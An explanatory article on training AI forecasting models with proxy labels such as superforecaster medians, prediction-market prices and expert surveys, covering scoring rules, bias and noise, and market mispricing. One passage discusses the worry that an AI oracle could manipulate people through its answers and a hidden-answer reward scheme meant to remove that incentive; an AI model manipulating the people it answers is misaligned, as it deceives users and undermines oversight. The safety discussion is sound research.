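# Training forecasting models on crowd, market and expert forecasts instead of outcomes

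## What is a proxy label, and why would anyone train on one?

A forecasting model is an AI system, now usually a large language model, that answers questions about the future with probabilities. Developers normally train it on questions whose answers are already known. Each question has an outcome label, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The training procedure compares the model's probability with this label and adjusts the model accordingly. A proxy label is a human forecast used as the training target instead of the outcome, such as the median answer of a group of skilled forecasters, the price of a contract on a prediction market, or the central estimate from a survey of specialists.

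Forecasting models already perform well. In 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting all sorts of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But developers mostly train these models on questions that resolve within days or months, and a question about 2040 will have no outcome to train on until 2040.

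### Questions and how they resolve

A usable forecasting question specifies how and when it will be resolved. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms. Each has a background description, a rule for deciding the answer, and dates on which it opens, closes and resolves. One asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. Under the rule, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern time on 30 April. The question opened on 17 April and resolved Yes on 20 April.

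Resolution is the moment when a question's answer is settled under the stated rule. A question of the form "Will this happen by that date?" can resolve Yes on any day up to the deadline, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline passes. The question date is the day on which the forecaster answers, and a fair test doesn't let the forecaster use anything published after that date.

### Scoring a probability

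A forecast is a probability and the outcome is yes or no, so scoring a forecast requires a rule for measuring the distance between them. The most common is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for forecasting without any knowledge.

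The logarithmic score is y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p), where higher is better and the maximum is zero. The same 70% forecast earns ln(0.7), about −0.36, if the event happens and ln(0.3), about −1.20, if it doesn't. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong gets a Brier score just under the worst possible score of 1. The log score for that forecast is about −6.9, and at 100% it would be minus infinity. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) limited every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% for numerical stability, which also means that no log score can fall below about −6.9.

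Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Let q be the probability that the event happens. A forecast of p then has the expected score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. If q is 0.7, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. The 0.21 included in both scores comes from the unpredictability of the event, and no amount of skill can remove it.

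From here on, q, the true probability of an event, means the best probability anyone could give on the evidence available at the question date. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses the example of rolling a six with a die, where the true probability is 1/6 even though the outcome of any roll is either 0 or 1. Nobody can calculate the true probability for an election or a rocket programme. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call it the "hidden probability" and treat every available label, including outcomes, as an imperfect estimate of it.

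People can check a forecaster's calibration, which is whether the events they put at 30% happen about 30% of the time. To measure it, people usually sort forecasts into ten bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will not happen, so a single miss is not evidence of a fault.

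Calibration is also not enough by itself. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% of the questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who knew that figure in advance and gave it for every question would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.204, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell which events were more likely. The untrained model in that study scored 0.186 and the best trained version 0.165. No forecaster can expect to score zero when the events are uncertain, because the q(1 − q) term remains however good the forecasts are, so the gap between 0.204 and 0.165 is more meaningful than it may look.

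### Two ways of training

Developers can train a model by imitation, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They supply a target answer and adjust the model to make that answer more likely. The target can include reasoning as well as a number. Halawi and colleagues had a language model write many attempts at each training question, kept those whose forecasts beat the human crowd, and fine-tuned a new model on them.

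The other way is reinforcement learning, where the developer supplies a score instead of target text. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a model a question and news from before the question date. The model produces four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A separate system with access to later news determines what happened. The training procedure scores each forecast against that outcome, subtracts the group's average score, and makes the above-average chains more likely and the below-average ones less likely. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error roughly halved.

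Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Subtracting that average gives −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, so the update reinforces the 80% forecast most.

In this arithmetic, y doesn't have to be 0 or 1. If the event hasn't resolved and a prediction market puts it at 55%, the developer can use 0.55 in place of the outcome. The four forecasts then score −0.07, +0.03, +0.05 and −0.01 relative to their average. The model, question and procedure are the same, but with the new label the update favours 60%.

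Levy trained models on the current prices of the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The reward was a version of the log score, m·ln(p) + (1 − m)·ln(1 − p), where p is the model's forecast and the market price m replaces the outcome. This reward is highest when p equals m, so a model scores best by reproducing the price. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that did not have this training. These scores measure closeness to the market, so a model could get the highest score while sharing all of the market's mistakes.

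### Where the numbers come from

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts ranked among the most accurate in past tournaments. The usual criteria, given in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), are a place in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or a very strong record on the public site Good Judgment Open. To make a label, a researcher asks a group of superforecasters the same question and takes the median. If five of them say 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 60%, the label is 12%. The mean would be 21%, because the 60% forecast raises it. Lee and colleagues report that the superforecaster median was more accurate than the median of ordinary members of the public in the 2024 round of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI and human forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.121.

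Trading sets a market price, without anyone asking the participants for a probability. A typical contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying the contract at 30 cents, and buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is below 30% can sell, which pushes the price down. People commonly read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. Some platforms, such as Metaculus, instead collect probabilities directly and pool them into a crowd aggregate as they arrive.

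Expert surveys recruit people for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe has 339 members, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, who answer a new set of questions each month. When the question asks for a quantity, each expert gives low, middle and high estimates, and the headline figure is the median of the middle estimates. Opinions can vary widely around that median. When the experts were asked how much of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter said more than half and the bottom quarter said less than a tenth. Across the whole survey, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's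 own uncertainty.

### One question, four labels

For example, a model asked in December 2026 "Will a person have walked on Mars by the end of 2040?" might answer 10%. The table lists the labels a developer might use, with invented figures.

| Label | When the developer can have it | Value | Squared error of the 10% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | End of 2040, or the day of a landing | 0 or 1 | 0.01 or 0.81 |
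| Market price today | December 2026 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Market price a year later | December 2027 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| Superforecaster median | As soon as the panel answers | 0.08 | 0.0004 |

Training on today's price would nudge the model's forecast up, while training on the superforecaster median would nudge it down, and in 2026 nobody can say which change is right. Next year's price would be a later-forecast label, which is still a forecast but can include information about what happened after the question date. If an uncrewed ship landed safely in the meantime and traders responded, the label would reflect news the model could not have had when the question was asked.

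ForecastBench uses a rolling proxy label to score forecasts on market questions. Until a question resolves, the benchmark compares each forecast with the crowd's forecast from the previous day. Once there is an official answer, it uses that instead. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) justify using the crowd's forecast by arguing in *ForecastBench* that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as resolution approaches.

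### What an oracle's designers cannot wait for

A substitute for outcomes is most obviously useful to people who want to build an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Oracles are appealing because a system that can't act in other ways has fewer ways to do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a clever oracle could still manipulate people through its answers. They propose occasionally hiding an answer from everyone, having an automated system wait for the event, and rewarding the oracle only on those occasions, with a proper scoring rule. Since nobody has read the hidden answer, the oracle gains nothing by slanting it. But the scheme requires waiting for the outcome, and for many of the questions worth asking an oracle, the outcome takes a very long time to arrive or never does.

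The clearest case for training on a proxy label is a question with a long horizon. Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules on questions that look 7 to 90 days ahead, and the questions written to train the agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) resolve within three to seven days. People also want to know about events much further ahead. ForecastBench asks some of its questions at a horizon of ten years, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench includes market questions with resolution dates as late as 31 December 2050.

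Old questions are hard to use for training a model in long-range forecasting. If a language model's training text runs up to 2025, the model may answer a 2010 question about the world in 2025 by repeating what is in that text. Lee and colleagues describe this as the knowledge cut-off problem. Even a question that resolved just after the cut-off is poor practice in fifteen-year forecasting if the training text covers the first fourteen and a half years.

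Other questions never get an outcome because they depend on a condition that never comes true. "If the US Congress doubled NASA's budget next year, would a person walk on Mars by 2040?" is a sensible question to ask before the budget vote, but it can't be resolved if Congress doesn't double the budget. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a medical example, in which asking an oracle whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tests the treatment on the occasions when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

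Other questions have no agreed rule for settling them. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English teaching, which informed people could debate indefinitely even with all the facts. The usual solution is to appoint judges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question on whether more than half of the institute's own panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work) exists, so even the outcome label will be a count of opinions. The median expert gave this a probability of 80%.

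Human forecasts are available in all of these cases, usually within days and often in large numbers. When ForecastBench started, its bank held 2,060 unresolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Karger and colleagues had the latest human forecast for each, updated nightly. A developer can start training on such forecasts immediately, on questions about any decade. But each label records what some people believed about the event, and the developer may not learn how wrong they were until 2040, if ever.

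## What does a crowd forecast give that a single outcome does not?

A forecasting model has to learn probabilities, and a crowd forecast can be a better estimate of a probability than a single outcome, even though the outcome label is correct by definition and human forecasts often aren't. If an event has a true probability of 30%, the outcome label is either 0% or 100%, so it misses by 30 or 70 percentage points, while a crowd forecast of 40% misses by 10.

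### How far each label is from the true probability

The squared distance between an outcome and the true probability q averages q(1 − q), which is the part of the expected Brier score that no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 30% probability, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

A proxy label can be wrong because of bias or noise. Bias, b, is an error that repeats across similar questions, as when a crowd overestimates the probability of a certain kind of event by five points every time. Noise varies from question to question, for instance because different people answered, and it averages out. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, the proxy's average squared distance from q is b² + s². With a bias of 0.05 and noise of 0.10, this is 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125, about a seventeenth of the outcome's 0.21.

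The numbers are invented, but a crowd would have to be very inaccurate to do worse than the outcome on an uncertain question. Even with no noise, it would need a bias of 46 points to do as badly. Rare events are less favourable to the crowd. At a true probability of 2%, the outcome's squared error is only 0.0196, and a crowd forecast of 16% has the same error.

Developers train on many questions, though, and averaging reduces the error of outcomes more than that of the proxy. Over N similar questions, the average outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21/N, which approaches zero as N grows. The average proxy's error is 0.0025 + 0.01/N, which never falls below 0.0025 because averaging doesn't remove the bias.

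| Similar questions | Squared error, average outcome | Squared error, average proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |

The two are equal at N = 80. In general, this happens at N = (q(1 − q) − s²)/b², so the number depends heavily on the bias. Outcomes need 500 similar questions to match the crowd forecast if the bias is 2 points instead of 5, but only 20 if it is 10 points.

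Training a model on squared error has much the same effect as averaging its labels. Suppose the model already answers 30% to questions of this kind. Each label moves its answer in proportion to the gap between the label and 0.3. With outcomes, the gap is +0.7 three times in ten and -0.3 seven times in ten, so the moves are large but cancel out on average. With the proxy, the moves are much smaller, but the gap averages +0.05, so the model drifts to 35% and stays there however many more questions it sees.

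### What counts as a similar question

The arithmetic assumes that all N questions have the same true probability and the same bias. No real set of questions meets this assumption, and the model has to learn which questions are similar. Lee and colleagues use US presidential elections as an example of how few close matches there may be. These elections happen every four years, so 80 of them would take 320 years. A model can learn something from elections in other countries, but the circumstances differ each time, so the effective N for an unusual question may be close to 1 even in a training set of thousands.

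The arithmetic also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. If the crowd's noise has a correlation of 0.25 between questions, a quarter of the noise variance never averages out. The proxy's error floor then doubles to 0.005, and outcomes match the proxy's error at about 41 questions instead of 80.

Outcomes can be correlated too, and even a small correlation limits their accuracy. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on economic questions from a boom may get a model that does badly in a downturn. If outcomes have a correlation of just 0.05, their average squared error can't fall below 0.05 × 0.21, or 0.0105. That is four times the proxy's original floor, so no number of outcomes from that one period can match an independent proxy. Forecasts that people made before the boom don't contain the surprise, though they may share some other mistake.

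### The same trade-off in a simulation

Lee and colleagues built a small model of this choice around a spaceflight. In December somebody asks whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June. In February an early test succeeds or fails, and in March the outcome arrives. The true probability in December is

q = (1 − π)α + πβ,

where π is the chance that the early test succeeds, α is the chance of final success if the test fails, and β is the chance of final success if it goes well. With illustrative values of 40% for π, 10% for α and 60% for β, q is 0.06 + 0.24 = 30%. A crowd that has α and β right but gives the early test a 50% chance will arrive at 35%, which is the five-point bias from the example above.

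In the simulation, the crowd estimates α, β and π, and each estimate has both bias and noise. The bias is the same in every trial and represents mistakes that expert forecasters would make collectively even in ideal conditions. The noise changes from trial to trial and represents chance in which forecasters took part. Lee and colleagues simulated N events, averaged the December prices and the outcomes separately, and measured how far each average was from q. They did this for three patterns of error, varying the amounts of bias and noise and the level of uncertainty about the early test.

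The December price was the better estimate when there were few events, and the outcome was better when there were many. The more biased the crowd was, the fewer events it took for the outcome to become the better estimate. Prices from between the two dates were generally intermediate in accuracy, though in some settings they beat both. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using the question-date price when a training set has few similar questions and the outcome when it has many.

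They chose the error sizes to illustrate different cases, so the simulation can't locate the crossover for real markets. To find it, a developer would need to know the crowd's bias, and measuring that bias requires outcomes. With the figures used above, about 350 similar questions have to resolve before a five-point bias is twice as large as the sampling error. At 80 questions, where outcomes become the better label, the bias is still about as large as the sampling error, so the developer would have little reason to suspect that the crowd was biased.

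### Training on probabilities and on coin flips

Levy compared the two kinds of label on school mathematics problems with known answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a probability. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on the answers themselves. A second trained on simulated outcomes, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of being labelled 100 and was otherwise labelled 0. A third earned rewards only for formatting its answer correctly.

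After 512 problems, the model trained on the true probabilities was right about 75% of the time, and the model trained only on format was right about 67.5% of the time. The model trained on coin-flip outcomes averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so it was about four standard deviations below the first model. Training on outcomes usually left the model less accurate than training on format alone, with no useful labels.

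A real crowd would have a smaller advantage. Levy's probabilities had no bias or noise, and they all lay in the middle of the range, where outcomes are noisiest. The training method was also flawed because it divided each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which makes every outcome push the model's forecast about equally hard. A model that correctly answers 30% then gets seven pushes down for every three up and drifts towards zero. Without the division, the upward pushes are stronger and balance the downward ones. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets leaving the division in and says it weakens the outcome-based results.

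The same caveat applies to Levy's attempt to train models on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. But Turtel and colleagues showed that outcome training can work with enough questions.

### When a proxy rewards the right forecast

In reinforcement learning, the label affects training only through the score it produces, so the developer needs to know whether that score favours the right forecast. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) answered this question for human forecasters in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. They wanted to score people immediately, because few would wait until 2030 to be paid for a forecast about travel to Mars.

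Their rule is the Brier score with a proxy, m, in place of the outcome, so a forecast of p scores (p − m)². Suppose the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average is q. The expected score is then

(p − q)² + s².

The first term is the same as with an outcome label, so an honest forecast of q is still the best one, and the expected gap between any two forecasters does not change. The second term is smaller. In the running example it is 0.01, whereas with an outcome label it was q(1 − q), or 0.21.

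This works even if individual proxies are wrong, as long as they are correct on average. An outcome is itself an unbiased proxy that can only be 0 or 1. The log score works the same way because its expected value also depends only on the average of m, which is why Levy could use it with market prices.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule is strictly proper only if the proxy is unbiased. If the proxy has a bias of b, the forecast with the best expected score is q + b. A forecaster who knows the crowd's bias therefore gains by copying it, and training will move a model towards the same bias without any such knowledge.

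Bias can also reverse a ranking. Witkowski and colleagues use the example of an event with a true probability of 70% and two forecasts, 79% and 60%. The 79% forecast is closer, with a squared error of 0.0081 against 0.0100. But if the crowd average is 65%, the squared distance from the crowd is 0.0196 for the 79% forecast and only 0.0025 for the 60% forecast, so the worse forecast scores better. Any crowd average below 69.5% would reverse this pair. Forecasts that are far apart in quality are harder to misrank.

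The proxy also has to be unbiased at each level of probability, not just overall. Suppose a crowd gives 20% to events with a true probability of 10%, and 80% to events with a true probability of 90%. Its errors cancel over the whole set, but a model trained on those forecasts would still learn to forecast too close to 50%. Simple averages of many people's forecasts tend to have this bias, so Witkowski and colleagues used an *extremized* mean, which pushes the average away from 50%. If the average forecast is a, the extremized mean is a²/(a² + (1 − a)²), which turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16%.

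### Picking the better of two forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied forecasts of world events to the US intelligence community. They used only the forecasts each person made in the first week of a question, which after cleaning gave them 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. They then tested how reliably a proxy score could identify the better forecaster in the 210 pairs who had at least 60 questions in common.

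For each pair of forecasters, the researchers set aside 30 questions and used the outcomes to decide who had done better. They then scored the same two people on up to 30 other questions, once against the outcomes and once against the extremized mean. With 30 questions, scoring against the extremized mean gave the same winner as the set-aside questions 65% of the time, compared with 71% for scoring against outcomes.

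Both figures understate how often the better forecaster is identified, because a comparison based on 30 outcomes can itself be wrong. If each set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability c, two sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so an agreement rate of 71% implies that c is about 82%. By the same reasoning, Witkowski and colleagues estimate that the proxy score identifies the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

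With four questions or fewer, the proxy score did slightly better than outcomes. From five onwards, outcomes improved faster and the proxy seemed to level off below them, which suggests that the extremized mean still had some bias. The crossover at about five isn't comparable with the 80 in the earlier example, because choosing between two people is a different task from estimating a probability, but the pattern matches the bias and noise calculation.

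Agreement rose to 71% when the proxy scores came from the same 30 questions that would later decide the winner. That is as good as outcome scores from 30 other questions. Proxy scores are therefore useful for deciding whose forecasts to trust on questions that are still open.

When people are scored against a proxy that averages their own forecasts, they can all score well by agreeing on an answer that none of them believes. This matters less for models, because a model can't influence a label from an outside crowd unless the crowd has started copying the model.

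### How well proxy scores track accuracy

Later studies measured the relationship directly. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) took 515 Good Judgment forecasters, randomly split each person's questions into two halves, and compared various measures from one half with accuracy on the other.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
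| Past accuracy, using outcomes | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question | 0.52 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |

The proxy score was the best predictor among the measures that need no outcomes, and its correlation with accuracy on the same questions was 0.69. Atanasov and Himmelstein hadn't tuned the crowd average for accuracy, and they think a better one would probably produce stronger results.

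In an ordinary tournament people answer at different times, and those who answer later know more. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, removed that difference by having everyone forecast the same events at the same times. They focused on 175 people who took part in all five rounds, three weeks apart, and on 11 questions about politics, the economy and Covid-19. Their slides for a talk on the experiment, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, report a correlation between proxy score and Brier score of 0.56 for individual forecasts and 0.66 for each person's overall average. They also divided the 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways, and used one group to predict accuracy on the other. The average correlation was about 0.43, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein's summary.

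The proxy scores were better for identifying poor forecasters than for telling good ones apart. This makes sense because a forecaster far from a reasonable crowd is probably wrong, while score differences among forecasters close to it may mostly reflect the crowd's own error. This suggests that a proxy gives a weak model a reliable training signal, which becomes less informative as the model approaches the crowd's accuracy.

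Proxy scores can also help build the label. Wang, Liu and Chen (*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, 2019) ranked forecasters in 14 datasets using each of five scores that need no outcomes, including the proxy score. They combined only the forecasts of the top 10%, or the top ten people if that was more. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those from four standard ways of combining the whole crowd, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the five scores. In Himmelstein and colleagues' experiment, the people with the best proxy scores were about as accurate as much larger random groups, but selecting them didn't improve on the full crowd. The experiment had only 11 questions, so it had less chance of detecting an improvement.

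A developer who suspects that the crowd is biased can use methods that try to estimate the bias and correct for it. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) reports a test on more than 1,000 people who forecast over 100 geopolitical events, in which the corrected scores closely followed the real Brier scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that such scores did slightly better than plain proxy scores across 14 datasets, though they are more complicated to calculate.

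### Labels without the wait

The first practical advantage of proxies is that they save time. A participant in the Good Judgment Project recalls in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it took about 100 questions and nine months to tell skill from luck. Levy could collect current market prices and train a model of up to seven billion parameters in two to three hours on a single H100, a common AI processor. If the result was disappointing, Levy could make a change and try again the same day.

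Training on open questions also avoids leaked answers, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model tested on past events may be using information from after the forecast date, and describes the gold standard as asking about unresolved questions and waiting for the outcomes.

Developers can train their newest model on every question that has a decent crowd forecast today, using that forecast as a proxy label. With outcome labels, a new model has few usable questions, because few have resolved since its cut-off. Lee and colleagues point out that an older model has more usable questions but is less capable and less up to date.

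Searching for evidence is also easier when a question is still open. On a resolved question, the developer has to hide everything published after the question date, and search tools often return later articles. Levy gave the models old versions of Wikipedia pages for resolved questions, which was slow and expensive. An ordinary web search was enough for open questions, because the model and the market could both use anything published up to that day.

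However, the label can leak into the model's input. A web search on an open question may turn up the current market price, which the model can then copy instead of forecasting. Levy checked 1,024 background summaries and found that one contained the exact price and seven had figures close to it. Those eight were too few to explain the trained models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given the same summaries. A developer working with thousands of well-publicised markets would need to remove the prices from the summaries before training.

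## Where do market prices depart from probabilities?

A model trained on market prices will learn any gap between price and probability that recurs across questions. Herding and manipulation can cause such gaps. But a price can misstate the probability even when every trader is honest and well informed, because it also depends on how much money traders have and what else they could do with it.

Developers can look for these gaps in resolved markets by grouping contracts by price and checking how often each group paid out. They then adjust the prices of open contracts to match those payout rates. How well this works depends on what causes the gap and on whether enough similar contracts have resolved.

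### Prices and beliefs

People often describe a market price as the average belief of the traders. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the two can be far apart. Manski's traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected profit, so each puts the whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. If a Yes contract costs m dollars, one dollar buys 1/m Yes contracts or 1/(1 − m) No contracts. The market needs equal numbers of each, so it balances when a fraction m of the money is on Yes. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, then

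m = the share of traders who think the event's probability is above m.

Suppose traders each stake the same amount and their beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, averaging 20%. At a price of 20 cents, half the traders would buy Yes, and they would want four times as many contracts as the other half could supply. The price has to rise to about 29 cents, where 29% of traders still think Yes is underpriced. More generally, Manski proves that when the price is m dollars, the average belief can lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m². For example, a price of 50 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 25% to 75%.

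Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this depends on traders staking everything they have on any difference of opinion, however small. More cautious traders stake more the further their belief is from the price. Under log utility, a standard model of caution, a trader with wealth y and belief f buys y(f − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts at price m. Demand is proportional to f − m, so the market balances when the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. In the example above, the price would be 20 cents.

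They also tried other attitudes to risk. With beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief, but the gap grew as beliefs spread further. Traders bolder than the log-utility ones pushed prices towards 50 cents, and more cautious traders pushed them towards 0 or 100.

A training label, though, needs to match the true probability, and traders' average belief may not match it either. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made a similar objection to an early version of Manski's argument. It said that supporters of prediction markets claim prices predict events well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining traders' information predicts better. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that a wealth-weighted average may beat a simple one if accurate traders have become richer over time.

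Nobody can calculate Manski's gap for a particular contract without knowing what its traders believe. But if the gap usually leaves prices too close to 50 cents, a correction fitted on outcomes will remove the average effect, whatever the cause.

### Favourites and longshots

The best-documented gap is the favourite-longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely events cost too little. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this bias in a study of more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Low-priced contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while high-priced contracts made a small profit.

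On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how trades are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract had equal weight and 19.3% when every dollar did, though the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gain. The same purchases gained 4.1% when each group of related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, had equal weight. Politics and cryptocurrency markets showed the usual bias whether contracts or dollars had equal weight, but sports markets did not.

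These returns make the errors look larger than they are for training purposes. If a contract costs 1 cent and wins 0.8% of the time, buyers lose 20% of their money on average, but the label is wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. Averaged over all Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, the gap between price and winning frequency was under 0.25 percentage points by every method of counting. A gap that small hardly affects a Brier score, though it could matter to someone who needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk.

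Much larger errors occur in the middle of the price range. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, leaving out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Le summarises the error with an exponent, b. Leaving aside any general lean towards Yes or No, a price of m corresponds to a probability of

mᵇ / (mᵇ + (1 − m)ᵇ).

If b is 1, the price needs no correction. Prices are too close to 50 cents if b is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1. The extremized mean that Witkowski and colleagues used is the same formula with b = 2. The table gives Le's estimates of b for Kalshi.

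| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With b at 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and one priced at 10 cents to about 2%. The 13-point error at 70 cents is large enough to change which label a developer should prefer. By the bias and noise calculation used earlier for crowds, the average of about eight outcomes from similar questions would be as accurate as the uncorrected price.

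A correction fitted on resolved markets can remove much of this error if those markets share the same subject and a similar horizon. Le's model predicted b fairly well for combinations of subject, horizon and trade size that it had not seen, but poorly when Le left out a whole subject. Roughly half of the variation in b was estimation noise. Corrections for single events also may not carry over to parlays, which pay only if several results all happen. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that parlays on Kalshi tend to cost more than the prices of the separate results imply.

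A correction can also go out of date. Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that the biases will shrink over time. If they do, a correction fitted on old contracts would make new prices too extreme.

### Ten years at 4%

Traders normally correct a price that is too high by selling, but when a question won't resolve for years, they may earn more by investing elsewhere. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, and Yes trades at 20 cents. A trader who knows the true probability can bet against the event by buying No for 80 cents. That contract has a 98% chance of paying a dollar, so its expected payout is 98 cents. But 80 cents invested elsewhere at 4% a year would grow to about 118 cents over the ten years, so the trader does better by staying out of the market.

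If the stake earns nothing, betting against the event is worthwhile only when the expected payout of 0.98 exceeds what the stake would have earned elsewhere:

0.98 > (1 − m) × 1.04¹⁰, so m > 1 − 0.98/1.480 = 0.338.

An informed trader will therefore sell Yes only above about 34 cents. Buying Yes also has to return more than the 4%, so it is worthwhile only below 0.02/1.480, or about 1.4 cents. Between 1.4 and 34 cents, a trader who knows that the probability is 2% has no financial reason to trade, so a few optimists could keep the price at 10 or 30 cents.

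Interest on stakes narrows this range. If the platform pays the same 4% that traders can earn elsewhere, selling becomes profitable as soon as the price passes 2 cents. If it pays less, selling remains unprofitable at some prices above 2 cents. The table shows the highest Yes price at which selling is still unprofitable, for the same 2% event and with 4% available elsewhere. It assumes that any interest accrues on the original stake and compounds.

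| Time to resolution | Stake earns nothing | Stake earns 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.1 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 1 year | 5.8 cents | 3.0 cents |
| 5 years | 19.5 cents | 7.3 cents |
| 10 years | 33.8 cents | 13.8 cents |
| 25 years | 63.2 cents | 37.7 cents |

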